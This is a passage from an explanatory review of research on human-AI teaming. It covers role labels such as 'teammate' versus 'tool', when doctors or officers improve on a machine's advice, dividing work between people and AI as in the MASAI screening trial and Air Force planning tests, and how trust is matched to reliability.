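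Christopher Miller, who studies etiquette between people and machines, defended a view like this in the forum. He blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but he is more likely to blame a robot when it does something harmful. He thinks people respond to machines more as they would to other people when the machines behave in complex, independent ways. Joseph Lyons, lead author of the review that compared autopilots with drone wingmen, added that many machines are tools that may be "teammate-like" at times. Stephen Gilbert pointed out that people also sometimes treat human teammates like tools, especially under time pressure.

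Lyons and Kevin Wynne have developed a questionnaire to measure how much like a teammate a machine seems. As McCarthy describes it, people rate the machine on five-point scales that cover six qualities:

- its ability to act for itself
- its goodwill
- how far its work and theirs depend on each other
- its attention to the relationship
- how richly it communicates
- whether it seems to have a mind and to share their understanding of the task

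These qualities can vary independently, so a single overall score can mislead. The emergency doctor might depend completely on a program that watches for bleeding and communicates only with a single tone. A chatty assistant that orders stationery could get the same average score by being friendly. The questionnaire also measures people's perceptions, so a designer could raise several ratings by adding a warm voice without making the machine any better at coordinating.

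Treating the difference as one of degree also leaves open how much of each quality a particular job needs. *Emerging Scholars' Showcase* reports that researchers have no agreed way to distinguish the roles an AI can have in a work group and lack finer categories than "teammate" and "supportive tool". Gilbert thinks such labels matter less than whether people have an accurate idea of what the machine can do. He compares giving people that idea to introducing an uncle who has had a stroke by explaining that he understands everything but sometimes can't find the right word. People who hear this become more patient with him, and they learn more from it than from the word "uncle".

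### What a designer would do differently

A designer who thought of the diagnostic program as a working animal would give it a few distinctive signals and wouldn't make it talk like a colleague. The hospital would give the doctor a chart showing how reliable the program is for different kinds of patients and when particular readings are missing, and would check the chart again after every update. A designer who wanted a sidekick would first watch the doctor work. The program might then fetch old scans and draft her notes before she asked.

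Someone designing a joint cognitive system would test doctors, nurses and the program together on realistic cases, including some that the program gets wrong. The tests might show that the best improvement is to have a nurse measure blood pressure in both arms before the program displays a diagnosis. A designer who thinks only about what kind of partner the program should be could easily miss this, because it changes the nurse's job, not the program. A designer who treats the difference between teammate and tool as a matter of degree would choose each feature separately. The program could monitor constantly for bleeding, as a teammate might, without having a name or a voice.

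These designers would disagree about what the program should do if the doctor dismissed three warnings of a torn aorta in one night. The sidekick's designer might let the program learn from the dismissals and warn her less often. The designer who had a dog in mind would keep the signal the same so that the doctor could keep learning what it meant. The one who chose each feature separately could make the warning quieter without making it less frequent. The designer of the joint system would test all of these versions with working crews and count how many torn aortas each crew missed.

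## Whether calling a machine a teammate changes how people treat it

A hospital could introduce the same diagnostic program to its staff as a tool, as decision support or as a new teammate. Groom expected the word "teammate" to raise expectations that a machine would fail to meet. Other researchers hope the word will lead people to cooperate with a machine as they do with colleagues. One reason to think it might is that even matching pens and nametags can make a human group more willing to accept a newcomer's ideas.

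In *What's in a Name?*, Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026) mention this finding but note that few researchers have tested whether a role label does the same for a machine. They tested it with a survey and two experiments.

### Perceived mind

Harris-Watson and colleagues think a label works by changing *perceived mind*, the mental states that people attribute to something, whether or not it has them. Its two parts are *agency*, which covers reasoning, planning and setting goals, and *conscious experience*, which covers feelings and sensations. A doctor might attribute a lot of agency to her diagnostic program but no conscious experience.

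They measured acceptance by asking people whether they found the AI useful and easy to work with. In the experiments, they also asked whether people intended to work with it. They measured both *cognitive trust*, a judgement that a partner is competent and reliable, and *affective trust*, a feeling that the partner cares.

The survey covered 751 employees in the United States who used AI at work at least once a week. Each chose one AI system and rated how far they considered it a tool, a support and a teammate. Employees who saw the AI more as a teammate perceived more mind in it than those who saw it more as a tool. Those who perceived more agency in the AI found it more useful and easier to use, and had more cognitive trust in it. Those who perceived more conscious experience had more affective trust. But the survey can't show whether seeing an AI as a teammate came before or after these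 judgments. An employee may start to think of an AI as a teammate because it has already saved her hours of work.

In the experiments, students read a short scenario in which a newcomer joined their team. In the first experiment, with 485 students, the newcomer was either an AI or a person and was described as either a "teammate" or "support". On a seven-point scale, students rated the AI's agency 4.68 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called support, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The label had no clear effect on ratings of the AI's conscious experience, which stayed below 3, or on how students saw a human newcomer.

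The second experiment compared the labels "teammate" and "tool" among 505 students, and all the newcomers were AI. This time "teammate" clearly raised how much agency and conscious experience students perceived in the AI. Students who perceived more agency also accepted the AI more, so the researchers could estimate how much the label had raised acceptance through perceived agency. They then estimated the label's effect on acceptance with perceived mind held constant, as if comparing students who saw the same amount of mind in the AI.

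| Measure of acceptance | Effect of "teammate" through agency | Effect of "teammate" with perceived mind held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 |

The two effects partly cancel out. A simple comparison of the labels showed no significant difference on two of the three measures. Harris-Watson and colleagues conclude that seeing an AI as a teammate is different from being told it is one. Employees who already saw their AI as a teammate accepted it more, but a manager can't produce the same attitude just by calling it a teammate. The researchers suggest that doing so may also make people feel threatened or worry about their jobs.

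The negative figures are less reliable than they look. The researchers randomly assigned the labels, but not how much mind each student perceived in the AI. A student who attributes a lot of agency to something called a tool may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, while a student who attributes the same agency to a "teammate" may only be responding to the word. Comparing the two would make the "teammate" label look harmful even if it had put nobody off. Harris-Watson and colleagues also report that the negative effect didn't appear consistently across their studies.

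They suggest "support" as a compromise that might raise perceived agency without the risks of "teammate". Neither experiment compared "support" with "tool", so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. Both experiments also excluded the students who failed checks on their attention or their memory of the scenario, about 45 per cent of the total. The results therefore come from people who had noticed what the scenario said about the newcomer, whereas a doctor who heard the word once at a staff meeting might not remember it.

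### When the label has no effect

People can also ignore the label. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine a day's work in recruitment or science with an AI described as either a tool or a teammate. Participants then rated the AI from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The average rating was 28 for the AI described as a tool and 31 for the AI described as a teammate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most participants apparently thought they were reading about a tool in both cases.

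Participants who did see the AI as a teammate felt more cohesion with it. However, their ratings on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.80, so both may largely have measured the same attitude. One statement on the teammate questionnaire, that the person and the AI "form a social unit", comes close to describing cohesion. An older study, *Humans Are Perceived as Better, But Weaker, Than Artificial Intelligence* (Shank, Bowen and colleagues, 2021), similarly found that placing an AI on a team didn't change how good or powerful people thought it was.

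Two sets of experiments at Clemson University produced opposing results. In *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates* (2024, first published online in 2023), Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues asked people about an AI they had not yet worked with. People felt slightly better about their job security and about adopting the AI when it was called a tool instead of a teammate. They also worried more about their jobs as the AI took on more responsibility, but less so if they heard that co-workers endorsed it.

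In *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate* (Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, 2025), 778 people worked with a commercial language model on a task in which they and the model depended on each other. Those to whom it was introduced as a teammate trusted it more and wrote to it more warmly. The change may be due to the real interaction, the better technology or both. People reading about an AI teammate have to imagine what it can do, but a language model's fluent replies make the word "teammate" more believable. Participants' earlier experience with AI still helped predict what they thought of it.

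### Whether people check a teammate's work

Trusting a machine more is useful only if the trust is warranted. In a preliminary working paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label changes how well people find a machine's mistakes. They gave managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents containing deliberate errors. Managers in the same field all received the same documents. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, another that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that they came from Alex, a human employee.

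Among all 813 managers in the analysis, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The researchers scored each manager's accuracy from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors the manager found with the share of their corrections that were justified. Managers averaged 0.48 when the AI was called a tool, and calling it an employee changed the average by less than 0.01.

The result was different for managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, as 23 per cent had reported in an earlier survey. In this group, the employee label lowered the accuracy score by about 16 per cent, from 0.44 to 0.37. When asked to divide 100 points of accountability for the documents, these managers also gave themselves about 9 fewer points and the AI about 8 more. The evidence for this shift is weaker than for the drop in accuracy.

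In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles uses the example of a spreadsheet to explain the shift in blame. Someone who finds an error in a spreadsheet usually thinks she made it, but if she called the spreadsheet Steve, she might think Steve made it. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a company with an AI agent called Kevin, where people respond to an error by asking why Kevin made it.

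Managers in the same group also asked for a second reviewer more often. Half of those with the AI tool asked, and the employee label raised this by 22 percentage points. The researchers paid managers for asking if they had missed more than half of the errors and penalised them for asking if they hadn't. Wiles calls this passing the problem along, but the paper's figures also suggest that many managers who had checked badly were right to want another check, because requests matched performance better under the employee label than under the tool label. Asking for a second review can work in an office if the reviewer is careful, but the emergency doctor may have nobody to ask before she has to give the drug.

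The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If managers with AI on the chart were as common in the experiment as in the survey, there were only about 60 of them for each label. They also tended to work for larger companies, although the researchers found that company size, industry and personal use of AI didn't explain the pattern. Companies decided for themselves whether to put AI on their charts, so something else about the ones that did may have made the label matter.

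The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, and checking a new product more closely than an established employee's work is sensible. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers' accuracy didn't drop comparably with his documents, so length of service probably isn't the whole explanation.

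Some accounts of the experiment leave out that its result applied only to companies with AI on the organisation chart. In *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), three of whom worked on the experiment, report an 18 per cent fall in errors found, and their firm's summary applies this to managers in general. Fortune (2026) and O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, also leave out the limit. A hospital manager who read only these accounts would expect giving AI a name and a job title to make most staff careless, which the experiment didn't find.

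### Names, voices and human behaviour

ALEX-3 had a name, a manager and a place on the chart, so the experiment can't show the effect of the name alone. Harris-Watson and colleagues cite research in which people trusted self-driving vehicles more when the vehicles seemed more autonomous and more human. Eyes, or the ability to move around a room, can also make a robot seem to have a mind.

Seeing more of a mind in a machine doesn't always make people more willing to accept it. In a retirement-home study cited by Harris-Watson and colleagues, residents were more likely to use a robot if they perceived less agency in it. People can also find a robot unsettling when it seems to have feelings. Older people who live with a robot may have good reasons to prefer one that doesn't seem to have its own plans.

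A machine's behaviour may affect how people treat it more than its name does. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Tokadlı and Dorneich, in which people rated an AI system as more like a teammate when it signalled its actions within their work environment than when it worked separately on a screen. A hospital could therefore call its program a tool and still lead staff to treat it as a colleague, if the program joined their conversation in a friendly voice. Staff might then take less responsibility for their work, as people did in the experiment described earlier when they shared a task with a humanoid robot rather than a machine-like one.

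### When more acceptance does harm

Most of these studies treat acceptance as a benefit, but whether it is one depends on how often the machine is right and how much harm its mistakes do. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) didn't test role labels, but it shows the trade-off. Participants received advice that was right 75 per cent of the time, through several interfaces. With one interface, they followed 67.8 per cent of the right advice and rejected 43.8 per cent of the wrong advice. With another, they were more willing to follow advice but no better at judging it, following 77.4 per cent of the right advice and rejecting 35.4 per cent of the wrong advice.

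In 100 decisions, the second interface would lead people to follow about seven more pieces of right advice and about two more pieces of wrong advice. This is an improvement if all mistakes are equally bad, but it does harm if following wrong advice is more than about three and a half times as bad as rejecting right advice. That could easily be true when the wrong advice is to give a patient with a torn aorta a drug that can kill them. If calling a program a teammate had the same effect, it could raise the doctor's average accuracy and still lead to more deaths.

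Vignettes can't show whether calling a machine a teammate changes how people treat it in high-stakes work. A student who imagines working with an AI has no patient, no deadline and no consequences to face for trusting it wrongly. Even the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, who had a time limit and real errors to find, were under far less stress than people in an emergency. Stress could make the label matter more, because a doctor has less time to check the program's work, or it could make the label matter less, because she forgets what the program was called.

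A direct test would have emergency doctors treat simulated patients under time pressure with the same diagnostic program, which the hospital would introduce to some as a "tool", to others as "support" and to the rest as a "teammate". Half of each group would get a version with a name and a voice, so that the researchers could separate their effects from those of the label. The program would give wrong advice in some cases chosen in advance. The researchers would record how often doctors followed right and wrong advice, which checks they skipped and whether the nurse challenged the program, then ask who was to blame for any error.

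The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose the label "teammate" reduced the share of wrong advice that doctors rejected from 44 to 35 per cent, about the difference between the two interfaces. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, researchers would need a little over 500 decisions about wrong advice for each label. If each doctor met five wrong recommendations, that would take just over 100 doctors per label, and probably more because one doctor's decisions tend to be alike. The researchers should also repeat the test after several months of ordinary use. To check the finding about organisational charts, they could choose at random which departments list the program on the staff rota during those months.

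## Whether people and machines together decide better than either alone

Suppose the emergency doctor's program has to choose between two diagnoses, a heart attack and a torn aorta, and she either accepts its answer or overrules it. Let *p* be the probability that the program is right. Let *a* be the share of its right answers that she accepts, and *r* the share of its wrong answers that she rejects. With only two possible diagnoses, rejecting the wrong one means settling on the right one. Their accuracy together is therefore:

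joint accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*

The pair does better than the program alone if this is greater than *p*, which happens when (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *p*(1 − *a*). In words, the doctor must catch more of the program's mistakes than she spoils of its right answers. Rearranging gives a condition that is easier to use:

*r*/(1 − *a*) > *p*/(1 − *p*)

The left side is how many times more likely she is to reject wrong advice than correct advice, and the right side is the odds that the program is correct.

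Suppose a program is right 85 per cent of the time, and a doctor accepts 95 per cent of its right answers. In 1,000 patients, the program makes 150 mistakes, and the doctor wrongly overrules it about 43 times. To do better than the program alone, she has to catch more than 43 of the 150 mistakes, or about 28 per cent, which a good doctor might well do.

If the program is right 97 per cent of the time, the odds rise to about 32 to 1, and the same doctor can't meet the condition. In 1,000 patients, she now overrules about 48 right answers, while the program makes only 30 mistakes. Even if she caught all 30, the pair would be right about 95 per cent of the time, less often than the program alone. If she caught half of them, she would have to accept about 98.5 per cent of the right answers for the pair to match the program.

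A human veto therefore loses value as a machine improves, even if the person uses it as well as before. A hospital with a very accurate program may still have reason to keep the veto, because the formula counts all mistakes equally. If following wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, a doctor who accepts 95 per cent of the 97-per-cent program's right answers needs to catch only about a third of its mistakes to reduce the total harm. The hospital also measured the program's accuracy on past patients, and that accuracy could fall without warning if a sensor fails or different patients start to arrive. A doctor who knows that the program is nearly always right may also overrule it less often, and only on strong evidence.

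Complementarity also requires the pair to do better than the doctor alone. This is usually the easier condition to meet when the program is more accurate than the doctor.

### Seven groups of doctors

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version of this condition and apply it to seven clinical studies. In each study, doctors made a diagnosis, saw a machine's diagnosis and then made a final decision. Five of the machines were simulated and two were real. The paper's counts are detailed enough to work out *p*, *a* and *r* for every group.

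| What the doctors judged | Doctors alone | Machine alone (*p*) | Together | Right advice accepted (*a*) | Wrong advice rejected (*r*) | *r*/(1 − *a*) | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 86% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 95% | 42% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 90% | 63% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
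| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 39% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 66% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Bleeding risk on video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 84% | 49% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Heartbeat patterns | 59% | 70% | 66% | 83% | 29% | 1.6 | 2.3 |

All seven groups did better with the machine than without it, but only the top three also did better than the machine alone. Catching the machine's mistakes was not enough to beat it. The radiologists who read knee scans rejected 66 per cent of the wrong advice, while the doctors who judged colorectal lesions rejected 42 per cent. But the radiologists also rejected a fifth of the right advice, compared with about a twentieth for the doctors who judged lesions. The radiologists overruled the machine correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times.

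The ratios also show how accurate a machine could be before each group stopped improving on it. The group with the best ratio in the table, 7.7, could have improved on a machine that was right up to about 88 per cent of the time. If the doctors had behaved the same way with a machine that was right 97 per cent of the time, every group would have done worse than the machine alone.

Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts don't fit this explanation well. In the four groups that did worse than the machine, doctors overrode it often, but in the wrong cases. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own diagnosis 68 to 87 per cent of the time.

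On the knee scans, the radiologist and the machine were both initially wrong in only about 5 per cent of cases. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would therefore have been right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with the 77 per cent that the radiologists achieved. Two partners can complement each other only if they make different mistakes. The radiologists and the machine did, but the radiologists lacked a way to tell which of them was wrong in a given case.

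The size of the best result is uncertain because the X-ray study used only 12 images. In all seven studies, the doctors also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the machine's. This may have made them slower to give up their own diagnosis than the emergency doctor would be if she saw the program's answer first.

### What many experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Most of the systems predate today's language models, so the analysis is now mainly of historical interest, but it shaped the research that followed.

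The analysis expresses every result as *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). They did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07), so an organisation that cared only about the scores would on average have done better to use only the stronger partner.

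The average combines opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one experiment show the split. In both, participants saw advice from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. Participants spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. Those classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the difference must lie in how well people chose when to follow it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, the emergency doctor would be a better check on the program for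 heart attacks than for torn aortas, which she rarely sees.

The type of task mattered too. The combinations did worse than the better partner alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, the average was positive (*g* = 0.19), but the analysis included too few of these results to rule out chance. A later intensive care study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, fits the pattern. Thirty health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. They gave a score of 4 or more to an estimated 85 per cent of the AI drafts that a doctor had revised, compared with 65 per cent of the doctors' own explanations and 53 per cent of the AI's. Doctors can keep the good sentences in a draft and replace the bad ones, but when they choose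 between two diagnoses they have to accept or reject the whole answer. Revising a draft also takes time that an emergency doesn't allow.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which appeared in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out the most unusual experiments shrinks this loss to −0.20.

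The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Over 90 per cent of the results therefore can't show whether people added anything to the machine. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, in what they call a sanity check. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the models in it are probably weaker than those now in use. By the arithmetic above, a stronger model would improve the joint performance of people and AI but make it harder for them to do better together than the AI alone.

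Both analyses mostly describe people who were new to the machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy (2025)* reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn, such as feedback on which answers had been right. There was tentative evidence that results were better in the experiments that gave this feedback. When the AI explained its advice, the combination did better than either alone if participants also got feedback and worse if they didn't. Nobody assigned feedback at random across these experiments, so other differences between them may explain the results. But the pattern fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people need feedback to develop skilled intuition.

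### Who gives the first opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI analyses a case first. Seventy American doctors had an hour to work on up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was GPT-4, instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each possible diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then gave their answers to the AI and could revise them after reading its response.

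Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing its source. The scale covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors scored 75 per cent with only ordinary resources, 82 per cent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 per cent when it gave the first. The difference between 82 and 85 could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher than those who saw it second.

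The AI alone scored at least as well as either group. Its score is 90 per cent in the abstract, which matches the median, and 87 in the results section. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between this and the doctors' scores with AI, but they graded only 30 of the answers the AI gave alone, too few to detect a small gap. The trial provides good evidence that the AI improved the doctors' performance, but no evidence that adding doctors improved on the AI alone.

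The study's most useful finding is that the AI's diagnoses were not fully independent of the doctor's, even though the researchers had told it to ignore the doctor's answer when forming its own. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use as a check, and a doctor may take it as confirmation. Doctors can also be drawn towards an answer they have already seen, so whichever partner goes second loses some independence.

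The obvious remedy is for the person and the AI to answer before seeing each other's answers. This has a drawback when the AI is the stronger partner, because a doctor who has committed to a wrong diagnosis may defend it. When the doctors asked for the AI's view after giving their own, their most important decisions improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to their design because ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly help doctors in an earlier trial with the same cases. That is plausible but uncertain. In the earlier trial, 32 per cent of the doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in this one, so prior experience may account for part of the gain. The 75 per cent baseline also comes from doctors' first answers, which they then revised with the AI, and some would have improved their answers on a second look without help.

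The doctors spent more than ten minutes on a typical case, and someone else had already taken the history, examined the patient and ordered the tests. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a trial with simulated consultations, comes closer to practice. It also found no significant difference between doctors with an AI and the AI alone, but its estimate is very imprecise. The assisted doctors' odds of being right could have been anywhere from less than half to more than three times the AI's.

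### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

In all these studies, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and a person chose between their answers. Another option is to divide the work. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher whose team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them by one standard measure, but its advice didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. The advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

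An invented example shows how this could work. Out of 100 patients, a program gives high-confidence answers for 70, and about 98 per cent of those are right. Its answers for the other 30 are low-confidence, and about 60 per cent of them are right, so alone it is right about roughly 87 patients. If a doctor takes over the 30 difficult cases and is right about 80 per cent of them, the total rises to about 93. This gain doesn't depend on her spotting the program's mistakes, and she can't overturn its right answers for the other 70 because she never reviews them.

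For the same reason, nobody catches the one or two mistakes among the 70. The arrangement also depends on the program passing on the cases it is likely to get wrong, and on the doctor being better than the program at those cases. If they are also the hardest cases for her, dividing the cases gains nothing.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious division of work with more than 100,000 women. In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, at least one radiologist still read each mammogram, but an AI risk score from 1 to 10 determined whether a second did. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

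*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was *interval cancers*, cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. These rates come to about 82 cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among the 52,872 in the other. The trial's design let the researchers conclude that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse by this measure, a weaker claim than the "12 per cent fewer" in some headlines.

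Other results were clearly favourable. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier analyses of the trial, which found that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading and that screening detected 29 per cent more cancers with AI.

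MASAI is the best evidence here that a machine can improve a decision about real patients. It doesn't show complementarity, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* notes that the AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers, so they got advice as well as a different share of the work.

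Few experiments directly compare using a machine as an adviser with dividing the work between people and the machine. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22) but could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work had significantly better results than the others, compared with both people alone and the better partner alone. However, that analysis tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ from other tasks. On this evidence, dividing the work is more promising than using the machine as an adviser, particularly where the machine is already the stronger partner, but nobody has shown that it works better in an emergency.

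The emergency doctor could divide a single case in this way. The program would read the electrocardiogram and check the drug dose, while she examined the patient and had the nurse measure blood pressure in both arms. Each would contribute information the other didn't have, and she wouldn't have to choose between two complete diagnoses.

### Battle planning in the US Air Force

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies had about two weeks to build AI tools for battle managers, the officers who match aircraft and weapons to targets and respond when a plan goes wrong.

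In DASH 2, held that summer, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts this at 400 times the speed. But Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the programme, said that not all of the AI's plans were workable. The faults were subtle. He gives the example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. An officer would need to know both the weapon and the weather to notice this, and would have ten plans to check instead of three.

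DASH 3 followed in September, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48 per cent of the plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard. These are the sponsor's own figures, reported in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article by the public affairs staff of an Air Force wing. The article omits the number of plans and who judged them.

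The comparison also favours the machines. It sets the best of several tools against typical people, so it doesn't show how the best human planners or the average tool would perform. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, adds several cautions. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their usual training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which people, unlike the software, forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had also reworked that material into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

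The 48 per cent figure is still a warning about how people plan when they are rushed and in unfamiliar territory, as they might be in a war. But although the series has "teaming" in its name, the published figures compare people and machines working separately. They don't show how many viable plans an officer and a tool would choose together.

The arithmetic of the veto is kinder to people here than in the emergency department. When the doctor rejects a right diagnosis, she is left with a wrong one. When an officer rejects a good plan, the tool can offer another in less than a minute. If the officer keeps rejecting plans until one seems acceptable, and each plan is as likely to be good as the last, the chance that the chosen plan is good becomes:

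*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

The share of good plans among those the officer accepts is greater than *p*, the share among all the tool's plans, whenever the officer accepts good plans more often than bad ones. If the tool is right 97 per cent of the time, an officer who accepts 95 per cent of good plans and rejects only 30 per cent of bad ones would raise the share to nearly 98 per cent. A doctor who accepted and rejected a program's advice at the same rates would make worse decisions than the program alone.

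The calculation assumes that each plan's faults are independent of the others'. If a tool ignores cloud in its first plan, it will probably ignore it in the other nine, and the officer may reject several bad plans only to accept another with the same fault. An officer who needs two minutes to check each plan also loses much of the time the tool saved, but without the check a subtle mistake goes into the operation.

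### An assistant in the cockpit

Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an AI assistant in real flight (Stanford Report, 2026). It runs on an iPad and searches manuals and emergency procedures, so a pilot with an unexplained fault can get guidance within seconds instead of leafing through checklists. Twenty-four pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25 through two specially designed scenarios, one without the assistant and one with it. The researchers wanted to measure the pilots' workload, their decisions and how well they diagnosed ambiguous failures.

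In early 2026, FlightGlobal reported that the researchers were still analysing the results and planned to publish them in an academic paper. They don't appear to have published it yet. So far, the trial shows only that pilots can use such an assistant in flight. The published results should show whether it helps them, if the two scenarios were equally hard or the researchers varied which one pilots flew with the assistant. The results can't show complementarity in the strict sense, because an assistant that looks up procedures can't fly the aircraft alone.

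A smaller study suggests that such an assistant could help or harm depending on how it works. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues had 23 pilots fly simulated versions of real fatal accidents. An agent with a simple interface, which spoke rarely but without being asked, greatly improved safety. A carelessly designed version built on a language model could increase the number of fatal accidents, because the model made things up. The Stanford team worked to reduce this risk in its own assistant. Pilots can't easily guard against it themselves, because the surest way to catch an invented instruction is to check the manual, and they need the assistant because they don't have time to do that.

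## How trust in a machine is matched to its reliability

A pilot who has no time to check an assistant's answer against the manual has to decide whether to follow it based on how much she trusts the assistant. Too much trust could lead her to follow an invented instruction, and too little could lead her to ignore a correct one. People made both mistakes with much simpler machines. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

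According to Lee and See, a person's beliefs about a machine produce trust, trust leads to an intention to use the machine, and that intention leads to reliance. Factors such as a lack of time or greater confidence in herself than in the machine can interfere along the way.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See describe trust as resting on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the machine does, including how often it is right. *Process* is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

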